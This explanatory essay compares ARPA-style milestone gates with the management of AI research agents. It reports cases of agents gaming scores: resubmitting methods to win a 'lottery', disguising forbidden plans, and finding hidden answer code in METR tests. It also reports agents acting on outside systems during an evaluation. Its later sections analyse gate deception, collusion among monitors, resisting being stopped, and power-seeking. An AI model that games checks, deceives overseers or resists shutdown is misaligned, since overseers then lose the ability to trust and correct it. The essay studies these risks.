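ARPA-H also changed directors. Renee Wegrzyn led the agency when it chose the NITRO teams, and the department announced Alicia Jackson's appointment later in 2025, after the cuts. Wegrzyn cannot have served the full four-year term set by law, because the agency was less than four years old by then. Jackson knows the ARPA model well, having been deputy director of DARPA's Biological Technologies Office. She had also founded a women's health company. NITRO continued after she arrived, and its teams passed their first gate under her.

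### The layoffs and the Cambridge hub

In September 2025, a House subcommittee proposed cutting ARPA-H's budget from $1.5 billion to $945 million. Congress kept it at $1.5 billion, and Trump signed the bill on February 3, 2026. That same week, ARPA-H laid off at least 15 people, about a tenth of its staff. Chun describes this as internal restructuring and gives no further reason. The agency had the money to keep those employees, but it may have planned the layoffs when it expected a smaller budget.

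A few days earlier, on January 30, an ARPA-H official had notified VentureWell that the government intended to end its agreement with the nonprofit "in large part or in full", under the subject line "Stop Work and Termination". VentureWell runs the agency's Investor Catalyst Hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which helps researchers with the business and regulatory problems of bringing a product to market. Work on one women's health project was to continue.

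Most of the state's congressional delegation demanded an explanation. ARPA-H then called the reports of a planned closure "false" and said it was evaluating vendors, according to Banker & Tradesman. The letter and the denial are compatible if the agency meant to replace VentureWell and keep the hub. Replacing the operator could still interrupt the work. The office of Representative Lori Trahan said the order would directly affect 59 people.

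The published parts of the letter give no reason for the decision and include no claim that VentureWell missed a target. The lawmakers said the hub was already producing "clear, tangible returns", and Trahan's office credited it with bringing nearly $300 million to Massachusetts organizations in its first year. That figure doesn't show whether the hub helped any treatment reach patients.

### Is a change of priorities a good reason to stop?

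The administration has made its case only briefly, but a reasonable argument supports it. The ARPA model is partly meant to let an agency move money quickly. New DARPA managers may drop work they inherit, and DARPA ended its nuclear rocket, its seaplane and other programs without saying that a team had failed. Voters also elect a government partly to decide which problems deserve public money. If ARPA-H could stop only failing programs, it would have to keep paying for successful work on a problem that no longer seemed important, and it would have less money for new programs such as ADVOCATE.

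Critics can reply that when ARPA-H sets milestones, it also promises researchers that they can expect to continue if they meet difficult targets. Researchers accept close supervision and short deadlines partly because of this promise, and companies may invest their own money. If the government can end the work regardless of the results, meeting the targets is worth less to both.

The risk of a political termination can also make researchers more cautious. In the earlier example of a researcher with five years of funding, a risky new method produced 4.1 useful results on average and an established one produced 4. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the government will end the funding after the first year, however well the work is going. Both methods then produce 3.2 useful results on average. If the risk is any higher, the established method is better, because it produces more in the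 first year.

Outsiders also learn less from each decision. Suppose an agency has 100 projects and stops the 20 that miss their targets. An investor who hears that a project has ended knows it missed its targets. If the government then ends another 20 for policy reasons, half of the stopped projects were on track, and the investor can't tell which half. A good technology may lose its next backer because its project looks like a failure.

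Better results could save a project at a milestone review, but a team can do nothing when its subject falls out of favor. The end of DARPA's nuclear rocket program falls somewhere between these cases. Its engineers could not control launch prices, but anyone can check whether launches became cheaper and whether that weakened the case for the rocket. Nobody can check a program against "Administration priorities" in the same way, especially when the program appears to fit them.

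The law supports the critics more than the administration. It expressly lets ARPA-H's director end programs that are not achieving their goals, which suggests that Congress mainly had poor performance in mind. This does not make the 2025 decisions illegal, because the government can usually end its contracts for convenience as well.

I would not conclude from this that governments should never redirect such programs.

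A new administration that wants to end programs could often do so between phases, by letting teams finish their current phase and not funding the next. The public would then at least get a result for the money already spent. ARPA-H could also publish how each team was doing when its funding ended, so that people don't mistake a change of policy for a technical failure.

### What ARPA-H can show so far

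ARPA-H has shown that it can turn a broad medical aim into numerical targets, bring competing teams to a first gate in about two years and stop funding some of them. The agency also kept making awards after the cuts. ARPA-H's *Awards* lists six dated September 30, 2026, for research on proteins with no fixed shape.

ARPA-H is only four and a half years old, so it is too early to say whether this way of working produces better treatments. NITRO is due to run until about 2029, and even if its first trial succeeds, larger trials must follow before doctors can use the treatments widely. Moderna's vaccine reached the public during an emergency, and that was still almost eight years after DARPA's first small award to the company.

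ARPA-H's gates are also hard to assess from outside. ARPA-E let researchers count its missed milestones and early terminations, but ARPA-H has not yet published comparable records. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether Washington University and Case Western were dropped because they failed a test, because other teams were stronger or because the budget tightened.

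## AI research agents given bounded projects in 2025 and 2026

DARPA and ARPA-H keep most of their milestone results private. Some groups that have given research projects to AI agents publish far more, including budgets, scoring rules and many failed attempts. In the experiments they had published by September 2026, agents did best when a program could check the result and worst when experts had to judge the quality of the research.

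Four of these experiments are close enough to an ARPA project to compare. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave agents 68 unsolved mathematical problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train bad behavior out of AI models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents did on everyday tasks at the company. Agents were the performers in all four experiments, but the people and programs that filled the other roles differed.

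| Experiment | Who set the target, as a manager would | What limited the agent | Who judged the result at the gate | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Bloom, a mathematician | $300 and 72 hours per problem, with no internet access | A proof-checking program | Which problems mattered, and whether to pay for more attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | The researchers, who chose the behaviors and the tests | 48 hours in all, and about 30 minutes of training per method | An AI monitor before each run, and a scoring program after it | What to measure |
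| Kirgis and colleagues | The authors of the two papers | Six days and $3,000 of AI use, plus computing for experiments | The same authors | Whether to extend the deadline or ask for a rewrite |
| OpenAI | The researcher who delegated the task | The task itself, with no published spending limit | An AI classifier, for the published statistics | Research priorities, which results to pursue, and whether to scale up or stop |

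### Unsolved problems at $300 each

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open, he picked 68 that seemed especially hard and interesting. The agents had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program accepted only a proof or disproof of the exact statement, so the agents, unlike the speech teams of the 1970s, could not make their task easier.

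Five AI models each had one attempt per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, so a $150 limit would have stopped both attempts before they succeeded. An earlier gate would have been hard to design, because the checker gives a nearly finished proof the same result as a hopeless one.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated costs using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's attempts therefore ran well past the $300 limit. One of them solved a third problem for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it had exceeded the limit.

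That third problem dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős believed that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. Astra disproved this, but would have been stopped before it did so if its budget had been strictly enforced.

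But larger budgets did not help with most of the problems. Further attempts, some with more money, brought Astra's total to five solved problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution, compared with roughly $10,000 in the original test. Researchers completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any.

The test probably understates the agents' mathematical ability, because they also had to translate their arguments into Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, gives the example of an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of those solutions were in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 3 percent score was therefore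 a poor predictor of what a company could achieve two months later with its own AI and budget.

### Training methods and a hidden test

Chen and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, chose ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each behavior, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce it.

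An agent first read what other researchers had tried, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper. The agent could train a model only after approval, and it had a single processor for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

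The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests, so an agent gained nothing by neglecting the hardest one. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents. On that test, the highest-scoring method for each of the ten behaviors beat the untrained model.

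For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the rates Chen and colleagues give, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding processor costs, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was partly due to luck because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

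Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. This suggests that people contributed most by choosing the target and the tests, much as ARPA-H sets a goal and leaves the method to applicants.

However, the agents' methods would have been too similar for an ARPA manager who wanted competing approaches. For sycophancy, 98 percent of them used the same basic approach. The agents could read each other's results, which may have made their methods more alike, but sharing also seemed to help. When the researchers removed sharing in a single run, the score fell from 23 to 17 percent.

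The monitors did not prevent all cheating. A later review flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If a method deserves a score of 30 and random error typically moves each measurement by 2 points, the best of ten measurements will average about 33. Other agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan, but none of those methods reached the top three. The true number of cheats may be higher, since the reviewer was also an AI system.

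In a setup closer to how a company might use such agents, Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated test of the ten behaviors, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but the test covers only failures that someone already knew how to measure.

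### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on research that a computer program could not score. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a particular kind of AI model have changed in a way that makes its predictions unreliable. Researchers had already answered both in unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers.

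The agents, again running Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to badly chosen data, unclear writing and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence.

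Earlier trials had shown agents settling on an idea too soon, so the experiment's instructions barred them from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent, another AI working under the main one, judged that they had explored enough. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other agent tried six approaches, discarded all of them within 14 hours and then argued that no good method existed. The safeguard was weak because the subagent worked under the agent it was judging. At ARPA-E, by contrast, teams could ask for an easier milestone, but a program director had to agree.

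The agents' own AI reviewer read the drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the experts later found, but it could not withhold money, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside AI tool reviewed the drafts more favorably, both agents gave its review too much weight. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that the project had failed. A human manager might have stopped the work on the third day or sent the team back to look for a new idea.

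The agents also managed their budgets badly. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even after the researchers extended the deadline by a day. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and didn't start its larger experiments until most of the money was gone. Releasing the money in phases, as ARPA agencies often do, would have kept some for those experiments, but it wouldn't have improved either agent's ideas.

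The evidence comes from two papers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The judges knew that an AI had written both papers, and some of the researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Still, the reviews are hard to dismiss as prejudice, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

### How often OpenAI's agents needed help

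In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

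These agents had much closer supervision than most ARPA performers, who may work for a month or a quarter between reports. A researcher could correct an agent halfway through an afternoon's work. Less is lost when an agent fails under such close supervision, but its successes are harder to credit to the agent, because a task counts as a success whether the agent needed one small hint or a person largely rescued it.

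OpenAI published figures on its AI agents' performance on November 18. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that between March and October the agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models.

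OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and this could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. For example, if agents always complete 79 percent of monitoring jobs and 25 percent of coding jobs, their overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent when monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of all tasks. An ARPA manager could similarly improve a program's record by choosing easier projects.

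People still supplied most of the important ideas. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

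### Three scores for one model

A gate depends on its test, and an agent that cheats can make a test almost meaningless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

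METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol found hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
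| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70 percent if the evaluator counts it as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator discards those four attempts. The same work would therefore put the agent's time horizon below, above or right at 40 hours, respectively.

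METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure is the right one for a gate, because a manager should not pay for a result that a performer obtained by finding the answer key. The rule may underestimate what the agent can do, since an agent might cheat on a task it could have solved. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

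Agents can also do things they are not allowed to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a bounded evaluation acted on outside systems, and the company later paused some of its training.

Stopping one line of AI work may not reduce the total amount of work, because its resources can move elsewhere, as they do when a DARPA program closes. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

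### Systems that copy phases and gates

Several research groups have built gates into their AI systems. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes an AI project manager that takes a study through five phases. Other agents score the work at important points, the manager compares the scores with set thresholds, and a ledger records the cost. In *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications* (2026), the system starts with a contract that fixes the scope, the approved tools and the conditions for stopping. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a brain-imaging system in which a person or an AI critic decides whether a plan may proceed, and the critic can end the project.

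Some of these rules are stricter than those at ARPA agencies. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system for economic theory, checks work at nine gates. If the work fails one, the system pauses, and a researcher can send the work back, edit it, end the project or overrule the gate. Anyone who overrules a gate must record a reason. ARPA-E, by contrast, did not systematically record why it changed its milestones. The social science system in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) hides the results until a person has chosen the research question, so nobody can choose a question to fit the results.

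The gates do catch bad work. *OmniScientist* (2026) uses checks written in ordinary code, and a stage cannot end until it passes them or runs out of steps. About two thirds of the rejections in 36 runs concerned the selection of results, typically because the draft presented an analysis as a finding when it had found nothing significant. Only one rejection concerned a number with no proper source, so a gate that checked only for invented data would have missed most of the problems.

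In *Argus* (2026), AI reviewers rejected seven weak methods for one project before the system used many resources on them. The system then produced a study of why the methods had failed. All six of its projects produced papers ready to submit, but being ready to submit is a much lower standard than being accepted. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment also turned failed ideas into papers about failure, and the experts rejected those papers.

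Evidence on how much gates improve the work is limited. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) compared seven levels of human involvement on ten topics. A version with 19 targeted interventions scored best, at 7.27 for paper quality, and 87.5 percent of its papers passed. When people intervened only before the experiments, the score was 4.28 and 37.5 percent passed, because a sound plan did not stop the system from making unsupported claims later. More intervention did not always improve the results. The paper recommends intervening only at gates as a reasonable compromise for people with little time.

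*ResearchLoop* (2026) removed one gate at a time from a system that checks claims against evidence. Removing the evidence gate raised UR, apparently the rate of unsupported claims, by 5.41 percentage points. The full system also made fewer claims, which may explain part of its advantage. Its lead over simpler systems, measured on only 16 tasks, was of borderline statistical significance.

Both studies measured the quality of papers and claims, so neither shows whether a system stopped the right projects. ARPA-E's records could not settle that question either.

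Rules seem to keep research honest better than they direct it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) ran the same system on eleven lines of robot navigation research, with and without a stored record of one researcher's preferences. Both versions rejected about three quarters of their own hypotheses and obeyed the rules for fair comparison. The record made the system explore more widely and led to some successful designs, but the version without it trained the best robot controller.

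*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes a newer system in which the agent chooses the question. A person approves the instructions and would rule on any request for permission. The agent draws up five possible questions, receives one critique from another AI and decides for itself what to accept. A third AI, called the management agent, starts the run and passes on messages, but it gives no research advice and does not choose the problem, which is a manager's main job at DARPA.

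According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that agents can often produce research before anyone has a reliable way to judge it. Judging the research will probably be harder if the agent chooses its own question, because ARPA managers set the final test for a project before the work begins, and they can do that only if they know what the work is about.

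## Could AI research agents copy the arrangement? The argument, premise by premise

An agent that chooses its own research question is doing part of a program manager's job. ARPA agencies keep that job separate from the research, and the case for organizing AI research agents the same way rests on five premises:

- People can cut a large ambition into targets that add up to progress.
- A worker given a limited target has little reason to go beyond it.
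- Someone other than the worker can judge the result.
- Someone can stop the work, and will do so when necessary.
- The choice of the next target can stay with people.

If all five premises hold, an organization could spend decades trying to end a disease without any AI system having that goal. Some of the premises matter more for safety than others. The organization wastes its money if the targets don't add up to progress, but agents could do serious harm if they go beyond their tasks and nobody can stop them.

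### Drexler's services and agencies

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a detailed version of this argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a task within limits on time and resources. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined one very capable system pursuing its own goal. In his proposal, some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything. Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

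His favorite example is machine translation. A translation system may need a lot of knowledge about chemistry, history and human motives, but its only task is to translate the sentence it is given. A more intelligent system would translate better, but money or influence still wouldn't help it do so.

Drexler also applied the idea to medicine. The AI researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody needs to give one system the whole job. Biomedical research is already divided into many tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, managing projects and reviewing proposals. A different AI system could do each one, and people would keep close control over investment, experiments on living subjects and treatment of patients.

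In a later essay, Drexler called this kind of organization an "open agency". Some AI models propose plans, others criticize them, separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with schedules and budgets, and further systems monitor the work. He thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car, but that a project like developing a drug needs this separation. One powerful model could in principle fill all the roles, since the separation is between roles, not models.

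ARIA, Britain's counterpart to DARPA, has already taken up a version of the idea. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad sketched his own design. He later replaced it with Safeguarded AI, his program at ARIA, which he still considers an open agency architecture.

### Cutting up the ambition

The first premise held fairly well for DARPA's pandemic work but not for Strategic Computing, whose pieces depended too closely on one another. It probably holds for only some ambitions, whether people or AI agents do the work.

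Drexler's translation example is an easy case, because each sentence is a separate job and people can tell a good translation from a bad one. He calls it an open question how many other tasks are like this. Curing a disease is harder to divide, since nobody knows at the start which discoveries the cure will need. Cheap agents would let a manager try more ways of dividing the problem, but she would still have to recognize when a division was wrong.

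### Does a limited task limit the agent?

According to Drexler, an agent with a task of limited scope and duration would only waste resources by pursuing long-term power, and developers can train it not to. He also reports a counterexample from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a computer told to play the best possible game of chess could improve its play by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. A chess game is a small task, but a computer told to play the best possible game has a use for unlimited resources.

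ARPA targets mostly avoid this problem when they state a number, a deadline and a budget, as in "reach 200 watt-hours per kilogram by June for $3 million." Minsky's objection applies to open-ended goals such as "build the best battery you can."

Even so, an agent with a modest target has a reason to avoid being stopped before reaching it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the chance that people will intervene as a disadvantage to an agent, whatever its goal.

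An example with invented numbers shows how much a limited goal helps. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to an agent, and there is a 30 percent chance that a manager will stop the work at the next gate. Deceiving the manager would get the agent past the gate, but with a 20 percent chance that a monitor catches it and ends the project. Deception therefore raises the agent's average score from 70 to 80, before counting effort. If the deception takes effort worth 15 points, the agent does better to accept the risk of being stopped. If the goal were worth 10,000 points because it continues for years, the same deception would gain 1,000 points, far more than the 15 points of effort.

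A smaller goal therefore makes elaborate deception less worthwhile, but it does little to discourage easy deception. If the agent could pass the gate by changing one line in a log, even a small task would give it a reason to cheat. The temptation is also greatest when the agent expects to fail, which is when the manager most needs an honest report.

All of this assumes that the agent calculates this way and cares about nothing else. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that writers on AI risk often move too quickly from "power would be useful" to "the agent will seek power". Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems threaten humanity, one would have to show that they care so little about the consequences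 that they would accept a catastrophe to gain power. *The Veto Variable* concedes part of this point, saying that its argument establishes an incentive but does not predict what an agent will do.

Thorstad also tested Russell's story about a machine that gives everyone tumors to test cancer drugs faster. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is decent evidence that current models understand what people mean by a goal, but weaker evidence about what they will do over days of unsupervised work, since OpenAI agents in a bounded evaluation still acted on outside systems in July 2026.

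That incident suggests the premise is incomplete. A manager can limit the assignment, but the agent's behavior also depends on what it learned in training. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and in a setting with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out that training can produce motivations that don't add up to a long-term goal and may be as narrow as closing every bracket in a piece of code. So an agent's aims may be wider or narrower than its task, and a manager can't tell which from the task's wording.

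The agent's surroundings matter too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they offer, so in many situations knowing that power is useful does not help predict what the agent will do. It helps more if the agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent choosing between two laboratory tests within a fixed budget has no chance of that, while open internet access and a large bank account would improve its chances. Limits on permitted actions may therefore do more for safety than limits on the goal.

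### Agents that settle for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that settles for a result it considers good enough, whereas a maximizer always looks for a better one. An ARPA target seems to call for a satisficer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a satisficer is less safe than it sounds, because the easiest way for it to reach its threshold may be to become a maximizer.

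One reader illustrated the argument with a game show that gives paperclips as prizes. Sally is content with any choice that gives her at least nine paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or hold out for ten. Sally knows she would accept nine, so her average before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten and average nine. Sally can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

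Other readers replied that the problem is how the essay defines the goal. If Sally places no value on a tenth paperclip, both strategies average 8.5, so she gains nothing by changing. This capped goal is closer to an ARPA milestone, which a team either meets or misses. But as the essay also mentions, an agent with a capped goal can always become a little more certain that it has succeeded, so it might count its paperclips forever.

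Charging the agent for its effort would give it a reason to stop checking its work. Suppose success is worth $10 million, the agent is 99 percent sure of it, and each round of checking costs $20,000 and removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The next round raises its confidence to 99.9 percent, which is worth $90,000, so the agent should pay for it. The round after that is worth only $9,000, so the agent should stop. This works only if the agent pays for everything it uses. If it took computing time from someone else, that time would look free, and the agent could keep checking.

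The essay's author replied to one reader that if the agent were instead required to keep its estimated chance of success at or above a threshold, it could blind itself so that no new evidence would lower the estimate. A research team would be doing the same if it stopped testing as soon as its results looked good.

The objection is hardest to answer when an agent can build helpers. A satisficer that can't change itself could build a maximizer to do the work, and the maximizer might keep working after the satisficer's goal was met. A capped goal gives the agent no special reason to build such a helper and no reason to avoid it, and a helper told to find as many promising compounds as possible might be the quickest way to find a single promising one. The program's limits would have to cover every system an agent creates or hires, so that they all lose their money and computing power on the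 same day.

### Someone else to judge the result

DARPA's quantum program has independent testers, but one research agent in 2026 needed only its own subagent's approval to stop exploring. Independent judges must also be able to tell good work from bad, and there are too few experts to read everything agents could produce.

Drexler would use AI critics. He argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile, contrary to the usual objection that they would protect one another. Collusion becomes harder when there are many critics, when their training and information differ, when they judge each case without a memory of earlier ones, and when one honest critic can expose the rest.

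These conditions are sensible, but no one is required to meet them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents and their monitors ran on the same model. Copies of a model can also miss the same mistake without colluding. An agency would need critics that run on models from different developers, and even those models may have been trained on much of the same text.

Judges also rely on the performers' reports. Drexler suggests rewarding an AI adviser for how good its plan would be if someone adopted it, rather than for what happens after it gives the advice. Suppose a project would produce a result worth 6 points. An honest proposal has a 50 percent chance of approval, and an exaggerated one has 90 percent. An agent rewarded for the results it brings about averages 3 points by being honest and 5.4 by exaggerating. An agent rewarded for what the project would be worth if approved scores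 6 either way, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

However, developers see results only from projects that went ahead, so they would have to estimate the value of those that didn't. An agent could learn to impress whoever made the estimate. Drexler himself expects that competition between developers may favor advice that appeals to customers over advice that is good for them.

### Stopping the work under competition

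ARPA agencies can stop a team's work, although ARPA-E seldom did. With AI agents, the ability to stop the work depends on security, and the willingness to stop it depends partly on what rivals are doing.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known argument that competition will favor agents with more freedom. He compares agents with "tool AIs", which only answer questions. A tool might sort chemicals into likely and unlikely drugs and leave doctors to run the trials. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools for two reasons. First, people slow the work down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed. Second, agents should learn more because they can choose which data to collect next and when to stop.

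Speed would cause the same problem for research gates. A two-week review after a two-year phase takes up about 2 percent of the total time. If agents finished the same phase in five weeks, the review would take up 29 percent, and managers would be under pressure to shorten or skip it.

Branwen's point about learning threatens the ARPA arrangement less, because performers already choose their own methods and experiments. An agent inside a bounded project can have most of that freedom. The pressure would be to loosen limits such as the budget, the length of a phase and the list of permitted actions. A company that noticed that GPT-6 Astra solved an extra problem by running over budget would be tempted to loosen its own limits.

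Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of advanced AI, likewise says companies are building agents because it makes business sense.

ARPA agencies can resist this pressure because they control their performers' funding. When an AI company runs research agents on its own computers, it funds, manages and owns the performers. It can set up internal gates, but it can also remove them when a competitor gets ahead. The arrangement would be much more secure if an outside body controlled some of the money or computing power, or if a law applied the same limits to every company.

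### What human performers bring with them

ARPA contracts are fairly short for the amount of trust they involve, because much of what restrains a human team is already in place before the contract is written.

| What restrains a human team | What it does | Nearest substitute for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Careers after the program | A researcher who fakes a result may never work in the field again | The developer's wish to keep its customers |
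| Legal liability | Fraud or an unsafe experiment can lead to fines or prison | The liability of the company that runs or sells the agent |
| Reputation | Managers can ask how a team behaved on earlier projects | Test records for that version of the model |
| Separate employers | Rival teams have reason to expose one another's mistakes | Models from different developers |
| Slow work | A manager has months to notice a problem | Spending limits by the day, and forced pauses |

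The substitutes for careers and liability act on the company, not the agent. They give the company a reason to supervise its agents carefully, but the threat of prison won't make an agent hesitate mid-task unless training has taught it to behave as if it could be imprisoned. Reputation is also less informative, since a new version of a model may behave differently from the one that earned the good record.

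One advantage of an agent's lack of a career is that it may be more willing than a professor to report that an idea has failed. Human teams want another contract, so they have a lasting reason to make their work look promising. An agent has no income or laboratory to protect, though it could have a similar reason if training has given it a wish to continue. Its instructions must also allow it to report failure.

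### What agents make easier

One advantage of agents over human teams is that a computer can cut off their spending at an exact dollar amount, while a university that has hired people for three years can't easily stop paying them after one. But the limit has to be calculated with the right prices, and in Adamczewski and Bloom's test of GPT-6 Astra it wasn't.

An agent's operator can also keep a record of every search, calculation and message. No ARPA manager has such a record, and it could help show why a milestone changed, which ARPA-E's records do not. But nobody can read a complete log of a large project, so the manager would depend on software to find the important parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also argues that punishing visible misbehavior may teach a system to misbehave where nobody is looking, so it would be wise to keep some of the monitoring out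 of training.

Parallel teams of agents are also cheap. An ARPA manager with $3 million can fund one ordinary team, while the same money could pay for hundreds of short agent projects. Those projects would be less varied than their number suggests, because agents running the same model tend to choose the same approach. A manager may therefore get more from four different models than from forty copies of one.

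Stopping an agent project is also cheaper, because the agency owes no severance, and nobody loses a job. When DARPA drops a human team, its members find other work and the project is hard to restart, but an operator can store an agent's files and resume the project a year later. That would let the agency reverse some mistaken decisions to stop, so managers could end doubtful agent projects sooner than ARPA-E ended its human ones.

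### A disease program with agents as performers

Suppose an agency wants to end deaths from pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. A human program manager turns this goal into a three-year, $50 million program to find a drug ready for its first human trial. All the numbers here are invented.

| Phase | Agent teams | Limit for each team | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
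| Find a protein to block | 8 | 6 months and $750,000 | Blocking the protein halves new scarring in human lung samples |
| Design a drug | Up to 4 | 12 months and $4 million | The drug halves scarring in mice without serious harm |
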